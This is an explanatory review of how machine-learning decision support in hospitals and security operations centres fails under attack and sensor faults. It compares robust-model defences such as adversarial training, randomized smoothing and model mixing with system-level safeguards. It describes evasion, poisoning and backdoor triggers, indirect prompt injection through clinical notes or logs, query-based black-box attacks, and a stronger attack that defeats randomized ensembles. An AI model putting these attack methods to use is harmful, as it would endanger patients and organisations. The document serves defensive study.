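# How machine-learning decision support fails under attack and sensor failure in medicine and security

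## Decision support systems and the ways they can fail

A decision support system is software that ranks, flags or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person or a set protocol. Hospitals use them to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse, to move urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list and to suggest doses. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders, use them to sort alerts before an analyst opens them. Many of these systems now contain a machine-learning model, which learns from past cases how measurements relate to outcomes, then scores new cases.

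Because a person makes the final decision, a model's accuracy alone does not determine whether it helps or does harm. A nurse who looks at the patient can disregard a wrong score before it does damage, and a correct score is no use at the bottom of a queue that nobody reaches. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should judge a diagnostic model as one step on a path from test to decision, and that high accuracy on past records does not establish that the model is useful. The same reasoning applies to models that produce security alerts.

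### From measurement to action

Sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, is a common target for hospital alerts. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, a 2021 study of one such model, attributes about one in three hospital deaths to sepsis. A bedside monitor measures the patient's heart rate and blood pressure, and laboratory staff analyse blood. The results go into the electronic health record, alongside drugs, procedures, scan reports and staff notes. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running machine learning in hospitals, describes how the data then reach the model. Shared formats carry them between machines (HL7v2 and FHIR for records, DICOM for images), and a series of small programs cleans the values, groups them into fixed time intervals, rescales them and fills in missing ones. The model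 then computes a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on a screen, and a nurse or doctor examines the patient and may start antibiotics.

A fault can begin at any of these steps, and Khattak and colleagues warn that errors in data propagate through the pipeline. For example, a probe can slip off a finger, a blood result can be filed in the wrong patient's record, or a laboratory can change its units while the program that rescales values keeps the old conversion. The step that fills gaps needs particular scrutiny because it can replace a missing reading with a plausible number, and later steps may then show no sign that the reading was missing. Filling a gap can also hide useful information, since a test may be missing because the doctor saw no reason to order it.

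An attacker can use the same entry points and a few more. Someone who can alter the past records used to train a model can change what it learns. Newer systems also read free text. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis alert in which a language model reads the clinical notes, but only for patients whose score from an existing model, COMPOSER, falls close to the threshold. The addition reduced false alarms. For these borderline patients, the notes help determine whether an alert goes out, so any text an attacker planted in them could also affect that decision.

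In a security operations centre, most of the sensors are programs that record network traffic, logins and the activity of each computer. Detection models turn these records into alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how filters then shorten the queue and a ranking model orders the remaining alerts so that analysts start with the most valuable investigations. An analyst then closes the alert or escalates it, and after an escalation a colleague may disconnect a computer from the network.

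Some systems shorten this chain. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for alert triage by several cooperating language models, cites an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past choices, closes alerts it rates as benign and escalates critical ones. If AACT rates an intruder's activity as benign, a person may never see it.

Attackers also have different access to the model's input in security and medicine. A network intruder's actions produce part of the data that the sensors record, so each action is a chance to influence the input. Someone who wants to corrupt a sepsis alert first needs access to the patient's monitor, medical record or clinical notes.

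### Attacks and faults

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input at the time of use to make the model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard catalogue of such attacks. In the classic form it describes, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice makes the model assign the image to a class the attacker chose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives medical examples, including one in which researchers added noise to an X-ray and changed the prediction from normal to abnormal.

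Attackers can evade detection with crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation. Disguising a malicious program does carry one constraint that altering a photograph does not, because the program still has to run.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, in which researchers introduced malicious records at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A backdoor is a narrower kind of poisoning. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, such as a small square of white pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.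 Ordinary test cases do not contain the pattern, so an accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The software adds material from elsewhere, such as a referral letter, an email or a line from a server log, to the designer's instructions, and the model receives both as one run of text. Words hidden in the material can then act as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker plants the words in a resource that the model consults, instead of typing them in as a user. Indirect injection is more worrying for decision support because the user is normally a clinician or analyst with no wish to deceive the system.

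Spoofing means deliberately making a sensor report a false value. Sensor failure means a missing, frozen, offset, drifting or noisy measurement that no attacker caused. A heart rate stuck at 72 can look the same in the record whether a cable broke or somebody interfered, in which case the model will score it the same way. Unlike a broken cable, however, an attacker can look for a way around a check for frozen values once engineers add one.

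Vassilev and colleagues catalogue only failures caused by an adversary. Siva Kumar and colleagues, a group from Microsoft and Harvard, list deliberate and accidental failures in one table, and the accidental ones include noisy images and unrealistic testing. They also point out that seven of the 11 deliberate attacks involve no breach of access in the traditional sense. The attacker submits data as a legitimate user would, so access controls may not stop these attacks.

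Attacks are harder when the attacker knows less about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's structure and settings. Few real attackers are likely to know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to find the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can change an input slightly, check whether the score moved the right way, and repeat. If they include only labels, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

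An attacker can also train a substitute model, design an attack against it and use that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know how the system turns raw data into model inputs, for example, but not know the model itself. An attacker can easily send a thousand queries to a public email filter, but sending that many to a hospital's internal scan reader would probably require an insider, a stolen account or a copy of the product.

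### What an accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack. Both count all errors equally, so they can conceal differences between kinds of error. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 scans are urgent. The model finds 45 of them and raises 38 false alarms among the other 950, so it classifies 957 scans correctly, an accuracy of 95.7%. An attack that hides 20 of the 45 urgent scans that the model found would lower accuracy to 93.7%, and so would an attack that instead adds 20 false alarms.

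| Situation | Urgent scans found | Urgent scans missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45 | 5 | 38 | 95.7% |
| Attack hides 20 urgent scans | 25 | 25 | 38 | 93.7% |
| Attack adds 20 false alarms | 45 | 5 | 58 | 93.7% |
| Fault lowers every score | 25 | 25 | 18 | 95.7% |
| Model flags nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

Both attacks leave accuracy at 93.7%. Hiding scans raises the number of missed urgent cases from 5 to 25, whereas adding false alarms causes no additional misses but takes up some of the radiologists' time. The hiding attack also makes the day look less busy, because total alarms fall from 83 to 63.

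The last two rows show a more serious problem with accuracy as a measure. Suppose that a badly adjusted scanner lowers every score a little, so that 20 urgent scans and 20 former false alarms drop below the threshold. Half of the urgent patients now go unflagged, but accuracy is unchanged. A model that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 95.0%, higher than that of the working model under either attack.

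A hospital could fix part of this by reporting missed cases and false alarms separately, or by using net benefit, a measure that weighs the two against each other. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes a similar point about security teams, for whom a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally harmful. But even a full table of hits and misses would not show several kinds of failure.

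Decision support systems can fail by expressing more confidence than is justified. When a system reports 95% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about 95 of them should be right. This match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers is called calibration. Accuracy figures count an error made at 51% confidence the same as one made at 99%, though a radiologist may well recheck the first and accept the second. Attackers can try to cause high-confidence errors. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early evasion method, by Biggio and colleagues, that searched for altered inputs the model would get wrong with maximum confidence. Language models can also mislead without reporting a confidence figure because, as Baydili and colleagues note, fluent text can convey unjustified certainty.

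Floods of alarms cause harm by overloading the people who receive them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes alert fatigue as a mixture of high volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure that wears down analysts' attention and makes their decisions less consistent. Khattak and colleagues warn that the same fatigue in hospitals may lead to worse outcomes for patients. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also treats triage as a choice of which alerts to escalate with limited staff, so each needless escalation can delay a more serious investigation. An attacker can therefore use a flood of alerts to get an intrusion overlooked, even if the intrusion itself triggers an alert. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the American retailer Target as a case where the vendor's alerts were present but lost among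 too many others.

Abstention, in which a model passes a case on instead of answering, is meant as a protection. The sepsis model that can answer “I don't know” is an example. But a model that abstains unnecessarily returns work to the staff it was supposed to relieve, and its measured accuracy can still rise if only the answered cases are counted. The phishing detector mentioned above sent uncertain pages to security analysts, and among 4,600 such pages the researchers identified 100 that attackers had deliberately altered. Passing on the altered pages was the right response, but someone still had to review all the uncertain ones.

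A decision support system's explanation can be wrong whether or not its answer is right. The system may mark the region of a scan that supposedly determined its score, or list the measurements behind a sepsis alert. If the explanation is wrong, a doctor may dismiss a correct doubt, or an analyst may investigate the wrong computer. Accuracy figures won't show this error because they measure only whether the label was right.

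Overall accuracy also averages over patients, so it can conceal a failure that affects only one group. Suppose 20 of the 50 urgent scans come from one clinic, the model finds all 20 in normal use, and the attack hides exactly those 20. Detection at that clinic falls from 100% to zero, while detection elsewhere stays at 25 out of 30 and overall accuracy is again 93.7%. The same could happen to an age group or an ethnic group. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) suggests breaking accuracy results down by segment of the data, which would expose this failure if evaluators chose the right segments.

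Decision support systems can also fail in two ways without giving a wrong answer. First, a model can leak data. An attacker who only submits queries may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set, or copy the model itself. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a commercial service's credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in 10 minutes. Second, a model can answer too late to be useful, as when an accurate sepsis score arrives four hours late. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, in which specially made inputs increase computing time and power use. These attacks require only the ability to send queries.

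### Robustness, security and resilience

Much of this field uses definitions that NIST's 2023 text adapted from international standards. A system is robust if it can “maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances”. It is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or if it can keep its functions in the face of change and “degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary”. The text also defines resilience more briefly as “the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event”.

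Robustness, security and resilience overlap. NIST asks a robust system to limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting, which comes close to degrading gracefully. NIST also includes resilience in security, along with measures to avoid attacks, protect against them and respond to them. Yet a hospital also has to recover from adverse events that involve no attack, such as a frozen sensor. The three terms can be distinguished by emphasis. Robustness concerns how much performance the system keeps under bad conditions. Security concerns keeping attackers out and dealing with those who get in. Resilience assumes that some attack will succeed or some part will fail, and concerns how far performance then falls, whether it falls safely and how soon it recovers.

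These definitions may change because NIST is revising the framework that contains them. They had not changed by early December 2026, when NIST's website still described the new version as in progress. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the revision stems from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these removals concerns robustness, security or resilience. NIST is revising the catalogue of attacks more quickly. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft successor (NIST, 2026) that concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers, and it is accepting comments until 18 December.

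Resilience needs its own measure because robust accuracy does not reflect how long an attack goes unnoticed. Suppose two hospitals each read 1,000 scans a day with the same model, and the attack that hides 20 urgent scans a day strikes both. Robust accuracy is 93.7% at each. One hospital notices within a day, after the attack has hidden 20 urgent scans, and switches to its fallback, the simpler procedure staff use when they cannot trust the model. Here, that means reading scans in order of arrival until engineers have restored the system. The other hospital takes ten days to notice, by which time the attack has hidden 200 urgent scans. A recovery curve, which plots performance from the start of a disruption to its end, would clearly show the difference between the two hospitals.

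## The view that the model must resist attack

Some researchers argue that protection should start with the model itself, because an attacker can change its output by altering the input only slightly. If a change too faint for a radiologist to see switches the output from "pneumonia" to "normal", the model was probably not relying on the signs a radiologist uses to diagnose pneumonia. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded from such failures that models were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner".

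Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, extend the argument to patients whom nobody attacks. They describe a "confidence crisis" in which a model that depends on fragile patterns may also fail when recording conditions change, because nobody can guarantee that ordinary recording will never produce the disturbance an attacker would design. They also describe a financial motive for attacks. Malware that alters a heart trace before it reaches the model could trigger a diagnosis that lets a clinic bill for more treatment, and even trained readers would struggle to spot the fraud.

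On this view, the model's errors carry through to later safeguards. An analyst can't correct the model's verdict on an alert that it ranked too low in the queue to be reviewed. A second model may not help either, because an attack that works on one model often works on others trained for the same task.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested what medical models rely on. They trained a network on each of five sets of small medical images. They then altered each training image that the network had classified correctly, just enough for the network to assign it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with wrong labels. For each set, they trained a second network only on the altered images and tested it on the original test images with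 their true labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

The second network can only have learned from faint patterns that the alterations had switched. Ordinary models evidently use such patterns, which attackers can rewrite. But the experiment also counts against the strongest form of the claim, that a fragile model has not learned the task. The patterns predicted the right diagnosis on images that neither network had trained on. They therefore carry real information about the disease, at least in data from the same source, but a doctor cannot check them.

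### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training is the best-studied way to make a model rely less on fragile patterns. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal settings, or parameters, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

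min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, for example any change that moves each pixel by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 (written as 4/255). The inner search finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed input, and training repeats both steps many times.

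Nobody can search every allowed change to a large image, so engineers usually approximate the inner search with projected gradient descent. One step is:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L indicates, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The step moves the pixel by α in that direction, whatever the gradient's size. If this takes the pixel outside its allowed range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge of the range. Suppose a pixel began at 120, so it may lie between 116 and 124, and earlier steps have moved it to 123. If brightening raises the loss and α is 2, the step takes the pixel to 125 and the projection brings it back to 124. The search updates every pixel this way at once, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

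The steps might still miss the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best model for handwritten digits was still more than 89% accurate, but their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was only 46% accurate.

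### A guarantee from added noise

Adversarial training leaves open whether a cleverer attack would work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof instead. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. No change smaller than the certified radius R can alter that answer:

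R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise has standard deviation σ. At least a share pA of the noisy copies receive the most common answer, and at most a share pB receive the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with black as 0 and white as 1. A total change of 0.64 could change one pixel's brightness by 163 steps out of 255, or the brightness of 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

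The proof uses the worst model that would fit the measured shares. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the noisy copies shift with it. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, the worst model has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. The share of copies that keep the original answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, this share starts at 90% and reaches 50% when d is 0.64, beyond which the majority could flip. The proof doesn't depend on the model's structure, so it also covers very large networks.

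The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, so a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius. The system estimates pA and pB from a sample of copies, which leaves a small chance of error. The noise can also hide details that the model needs. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, one smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% of all the images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best model classified 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified.

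### Choosing a model at random

A defender can also keep the attacker from knowing which model will read the input. Suppose a security team has two detectors and an intruder has two attacks, with these invented success rates for the intruder:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% |

If the team always uses A, the intruder picks attack 1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If it always uses B, the intruder picks attack 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the team tosses a coin to choose between A and B for each input, both attacks succeed 55% of the time. Any other mix would let the intruder succeed more often, because attack 1 works better when the team uses A more and attack 2 works better when it uses B more.

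Game theorists call a random plan like this a mixed strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) recommends it even to defenders who doubt that attackers are rational, because the best mix minimises the largest loss any attacker could cause. For longer lists of attacks and defences, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) fills in a similar table and finds the best mix by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

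Li (2019) applies this approach to decision support in *Resilient Decision Making in Adversarial and Uncertain Environment*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation. Li examines weaknesses in medical imaging and anomaly detection systems, proposes a more resilient algorithm for them, and calculates the best random mix over several learned models. In related work on sensors, Li's *Adversarial Gaussian Process Regression In Sensor Network* treats detection as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender chooses a rule for flagging odd readings, anticipating that the attacker will look for harmful false readings that the rule will miss.

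Real attackers have far more than two options. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, let the attacker make any small enough change, with a slight penalty for each attack. They proved that no fixed model is the best reply to every attack, and that for any fixed model, some random mixture of models performs better in the worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that the attacker needs to randomise too. They also proved that the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side could gain much by changing only its own plan.

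How much a mix helps depends on whether one change can fool both models. In the example above, a third attack that beat each detector 70% of the time would beat every mix 70% of the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that mixing two models helps if and only if the gap between their error rates under attack is smaller than the share of cases in which an attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both.

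For instance, suppose an attacker can fool the first model in 50% of cases and the second in 44%. If in 20% of cases each model can be fooled but no single change fools both, an even mix lowers the attacker's success to (50 + 44 − 20)/2, or 37%. If that share were only 5%, less than the 6-point gap between the models, the defender should use the second model alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no uneven mix can be the single best choice, and that mixing these two models could never bring the attacker's success below 25%, half the larger error rate. They add that this share is hard to increase in practice because attacks that fool one model tend to fool others.

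The coin toss has to stay secret, and an intruder who can try again gets another toss. With a 55% chance of success per attempt, an intruder would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 91% of the time. Randomising may therefore suit scans, which a model normally processes once, better than network traffic. But a hospital would have to accept that the same scan could get different scores on different days.

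The defender could instead run every model and combine the answers. This ensemble gives consistent results, but according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the most robust designs need four to five times the computing. Its members may also share weaknesses. To make electrocardiogram models differ, Wiedeman and Wang penalised them for learning similar features and gave each one a different frequency band. The penalty added only about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 minutes needed to train each model. The combined method kept accuracy on clean recordings and gave better warnings of uncertainty under attack.

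### Defences that failed stronger tests

Pinot and colleagues also built a random mixture of two models. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the defence and tested it with a new attack. With one type of network, the mixture kept 61.1% accuracy under the original attack, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained model. Under the new attack the mixture kept 40.7%, which was worse than the single model.

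The original attack followed the gradient of the two models' average loss. That direction can lie between the directions that would fool each model, and so fool neither. The new attack targets the models one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. Against a different mixture of three models, it cut accuracy from 43.4% to 14.9%.

Many other defences have failed in a similar way. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount how Athalye and colleagues got past most of the defences of 2018 by showing that many had only hidden the gradient that attacks follow, leaving the weak points in place. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although most of the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no weakness. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper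 limit on the true figure, and it is less informative when the attack is weaker.

*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a one-step attack cut an image model's accuracy from 90.1% to 27.38%, and adversarial training then raised performance to 96.61%. The last figure is suspiciously good because it is higher than the model's accuracy before the attack. A one-step attack is also much weaker than one that uses repeated projected steps, so the result is poor evidence that the model can resist a determined attacker. Tools that detect or clean altered images have a related weakness, according to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), because they give no guarantee when they miss an alteration.

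Adversarial training has held up better than most other defenses. Researchers now usually test it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, which makes results easier to compare.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On average, the adversarially trained models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Against the best ordinary model, the gap was 7.7 to 29.5 points. The second comparison partly reflects better designs and extra training data, so the first is a fairer estimate of how much the training itself reduces accuracy.

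Robust accuracy also depends heavily on how large a change the tester allows. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 92.1% of clean images, 66.7% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, and 43.5% when the limit was 8/255.

In medicine, Mouton and colleagues give the clearest recent results. With a limit of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of their ordinary models to 0.04% or less, while adversarially trained models kept 57% to 74%. The training cost 2 to 12 points on clean images. They also tested the models on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and altered contrast. Two of the five tasks show the exchange most clearly:

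| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On tissue slides, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 12.5 points on clean images and raises it by between 57 and 74 points on attacked ones. By a rough calculation, it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 14% to 18% of the images. For the task with the smallest loss on clean images, 2 points, the threshold is about 3%. Few hospitals are likely to face attacks on 14% of their images, but an attacker who hides only urgent cases could do serious harm by altering far fewer.

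Older medical results vary even more. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, found that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of one chest X-ray network from 97.4% to 94.0%, and that of one retinal-scan network from 95.1% to 62.8%. Without adversarial training, a small five-layer network kept 88% accuracy under a mild attack on chest X-rays that left a large network with less than 1%. They therefore advise hospitals without security expertise to pick the smallest model that performs adequately. This advice is easy to follow, though the small network might do worse under a stronger test such as AutoAttack. Adversarial training "rarely restores baseline performance", according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026).

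The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also appears in security models. *FrameShield* (2025), a system that detects unusual events in video, became less accurate on clean footage after adversarial training. Training it with TRADES, a variant with an adjustable weight between clean and attacked performance, recovered a little clean performance but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset.

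### Attackers who ignore the limits

Critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. The phishing attackers described earlier cropped and blurred their images, and a certified radius of 0.64 does not protect against cropping.

Defenders of this view can answer that small changes are a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails when only small changes are allowed will also fail when larger ones are. Small changes are also convenient for testing, because nobody has to check whether the altered scan still shows the same disease.

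They can also point out that the mathematics does not require small changes. In the min-max problem, S can be any set of changes that an engineer can define and search, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition for mixing two models holds for any closed and bounded set. Researchers have already adapted S for heart traces. The standard attack leaves square-edged marks that no heart would produce, so Han and colleagues smoothed the changes to look physiologically plausible, and Wiedeman and Wang report that the attack still worked well. For malicious software, S could contain edits that leave the program working. But much of the difficulty then lies in defining S, and attackers can look for changes that the engineers left out.

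The corruption results are better evidence because nobody designed the corruptions to fool a particular model. On four of Mouton and colleagues' five tasks, all except chest X-rays, training against tiny deliberate changes also helped with these much more visible ones. However, the corruptions were artificial and the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so the benefit may not carry over to full-size scans from another hospital. The researchers also did not try training on corrupted images directly, which they acknowledge might narrow the gap.

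## The view that the system must tolerate a model that is fooled

Even the adversarially trained medical models described above misread many attacked images. Some engineers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and design the surrounding software and procedures so that a wrong output does little harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real-world applications may not immediately need a robust model, because attacks on them are unlikely or because measures outside machine learning work better.

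### When a robust model costs more than it saves

In the 2023 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues calculate when robust training is worth its cost in ordinary accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that attackers alter and z the accuracy lost through robust training. An ordinary error costs c, and an error caused by an attack costs a. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The expected cost per input is then:

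Ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + a·p

Robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + a·p(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models break even when z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. Few would meet that threshold, since the smallest average loss in Bunzel's comparison was 3.5 points. Raff and colleagues add that a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

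The answer changes quickly if errors caused by attacks do more harm than ordinary ones. If they do ten times as much harm, the same formula allows a loss of 8.7 points, and at a hundred times it allows almost 48. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ this much. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. An attacker who hides urgent scans also chooses the most harmful errors. For the tissue slides Mouton and colleagues tested, with attacks on 1% of images, adversarial training would be worthwhile if an attack error did about 17 to 22 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

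Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical in most settings, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do damage. Someone who can alter a scan undetected could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. They rate most poisoning attacks as unrealistic, partly because organisations can check who labels their data. They treat black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, but cite a test in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time under real-world conditions, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

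These ratings are the weakest part of the argument. They rest on the researchers' own judgement and on how few attacks have been documented, but if an attacker hid a scan, it would look like an ordinary miss in the hospital's records.

Finally, Raff and colleagues use eight published cases to argue that cheaper measures can make attacks rarer still. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been safer than relying on faces. In another, attackers evaded one part of a commercial spam filter, but the filter's other parts still worked.

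A third case counts against the argument. Security researchers took words from the list of trusted software inside Cylance, an antivirus product, and added them to malicious files. The product then accepted the files. Raff and colleagues concede that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it at home.

The argument therefore holds only where attacks are rare, the errors they cause are not far more harmful than ordinary ones, and the safeguards are harder to defeat than the model. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They also recommend them as a second line of defence after a breach has exposed a model or its data. They think hospitals face less danger for now, since criminals can earn more with less effort from ransomware, which locks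 an organisation's files until it pays. But they expect attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if organisations fix only their other weaknesses. Many security products already resemble the Cylance case, and a company that sells one scan-reading model to hundreds of hospitals is the kind of supplier they warn about.

### Limits on inputs and outputs

An organisation can make attacks rarer by controlling who can submit or change data. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to register or hold a key, and adding simple hand-written rules that must agree with the model before its answer counts. To protect training data, they propose a digital signature for each record and its label. Software computes the signature from both with a secret key, so the signature no longer matches if someone later changes either. An attacker then has to corrupt the record before anyone signs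 it, or get a job labelling data. A signature cannot show that a reading was true, so a false heart rate from a spoofed sensor would still get a valid signature.

Signatures also make recovery easier. Records signed before an attack remain trustworthy, so engineers can discard later ones, restore the clean data from an archive kept off the network and retrain. In the meantime they can roll back to an earlier model. Both steps require knowing roughly when the corruption began, which is difficult with a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. Rolling back also does little against evasion, because the earlier model probably has similar weak points. And if the laboratory has changed its units since that model was built, the model may misread every new result.

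Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining because an attack designed against last quarter's model may fail against this quarter's. But each retraining brings in new data that someone could have poisoned. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) points out that one compromised device in a hospital can supply false data about many patients and, over time, corrupt a model retrained on recent records.

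Staff can also check a random sample of the model's answers to estimate how common attacks are. If 300 randomly chosen answers include no attack, the hospital can be about 95% confident that attackers alter fewer than 1% of inputs, assuming that reviewers recognise the attacks they see. But if the hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, 50 of them urgent, attackers could stay below 1% and still hide nearly 10 of the urgent ones each day.

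Other safeguards limit the harm a wrong answer can cause, which is especially important for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into database queries. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. Language models lack this separation, so he advises designers to assume that attackers can fool the model and to
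constrain its actions with ordinary program rules.

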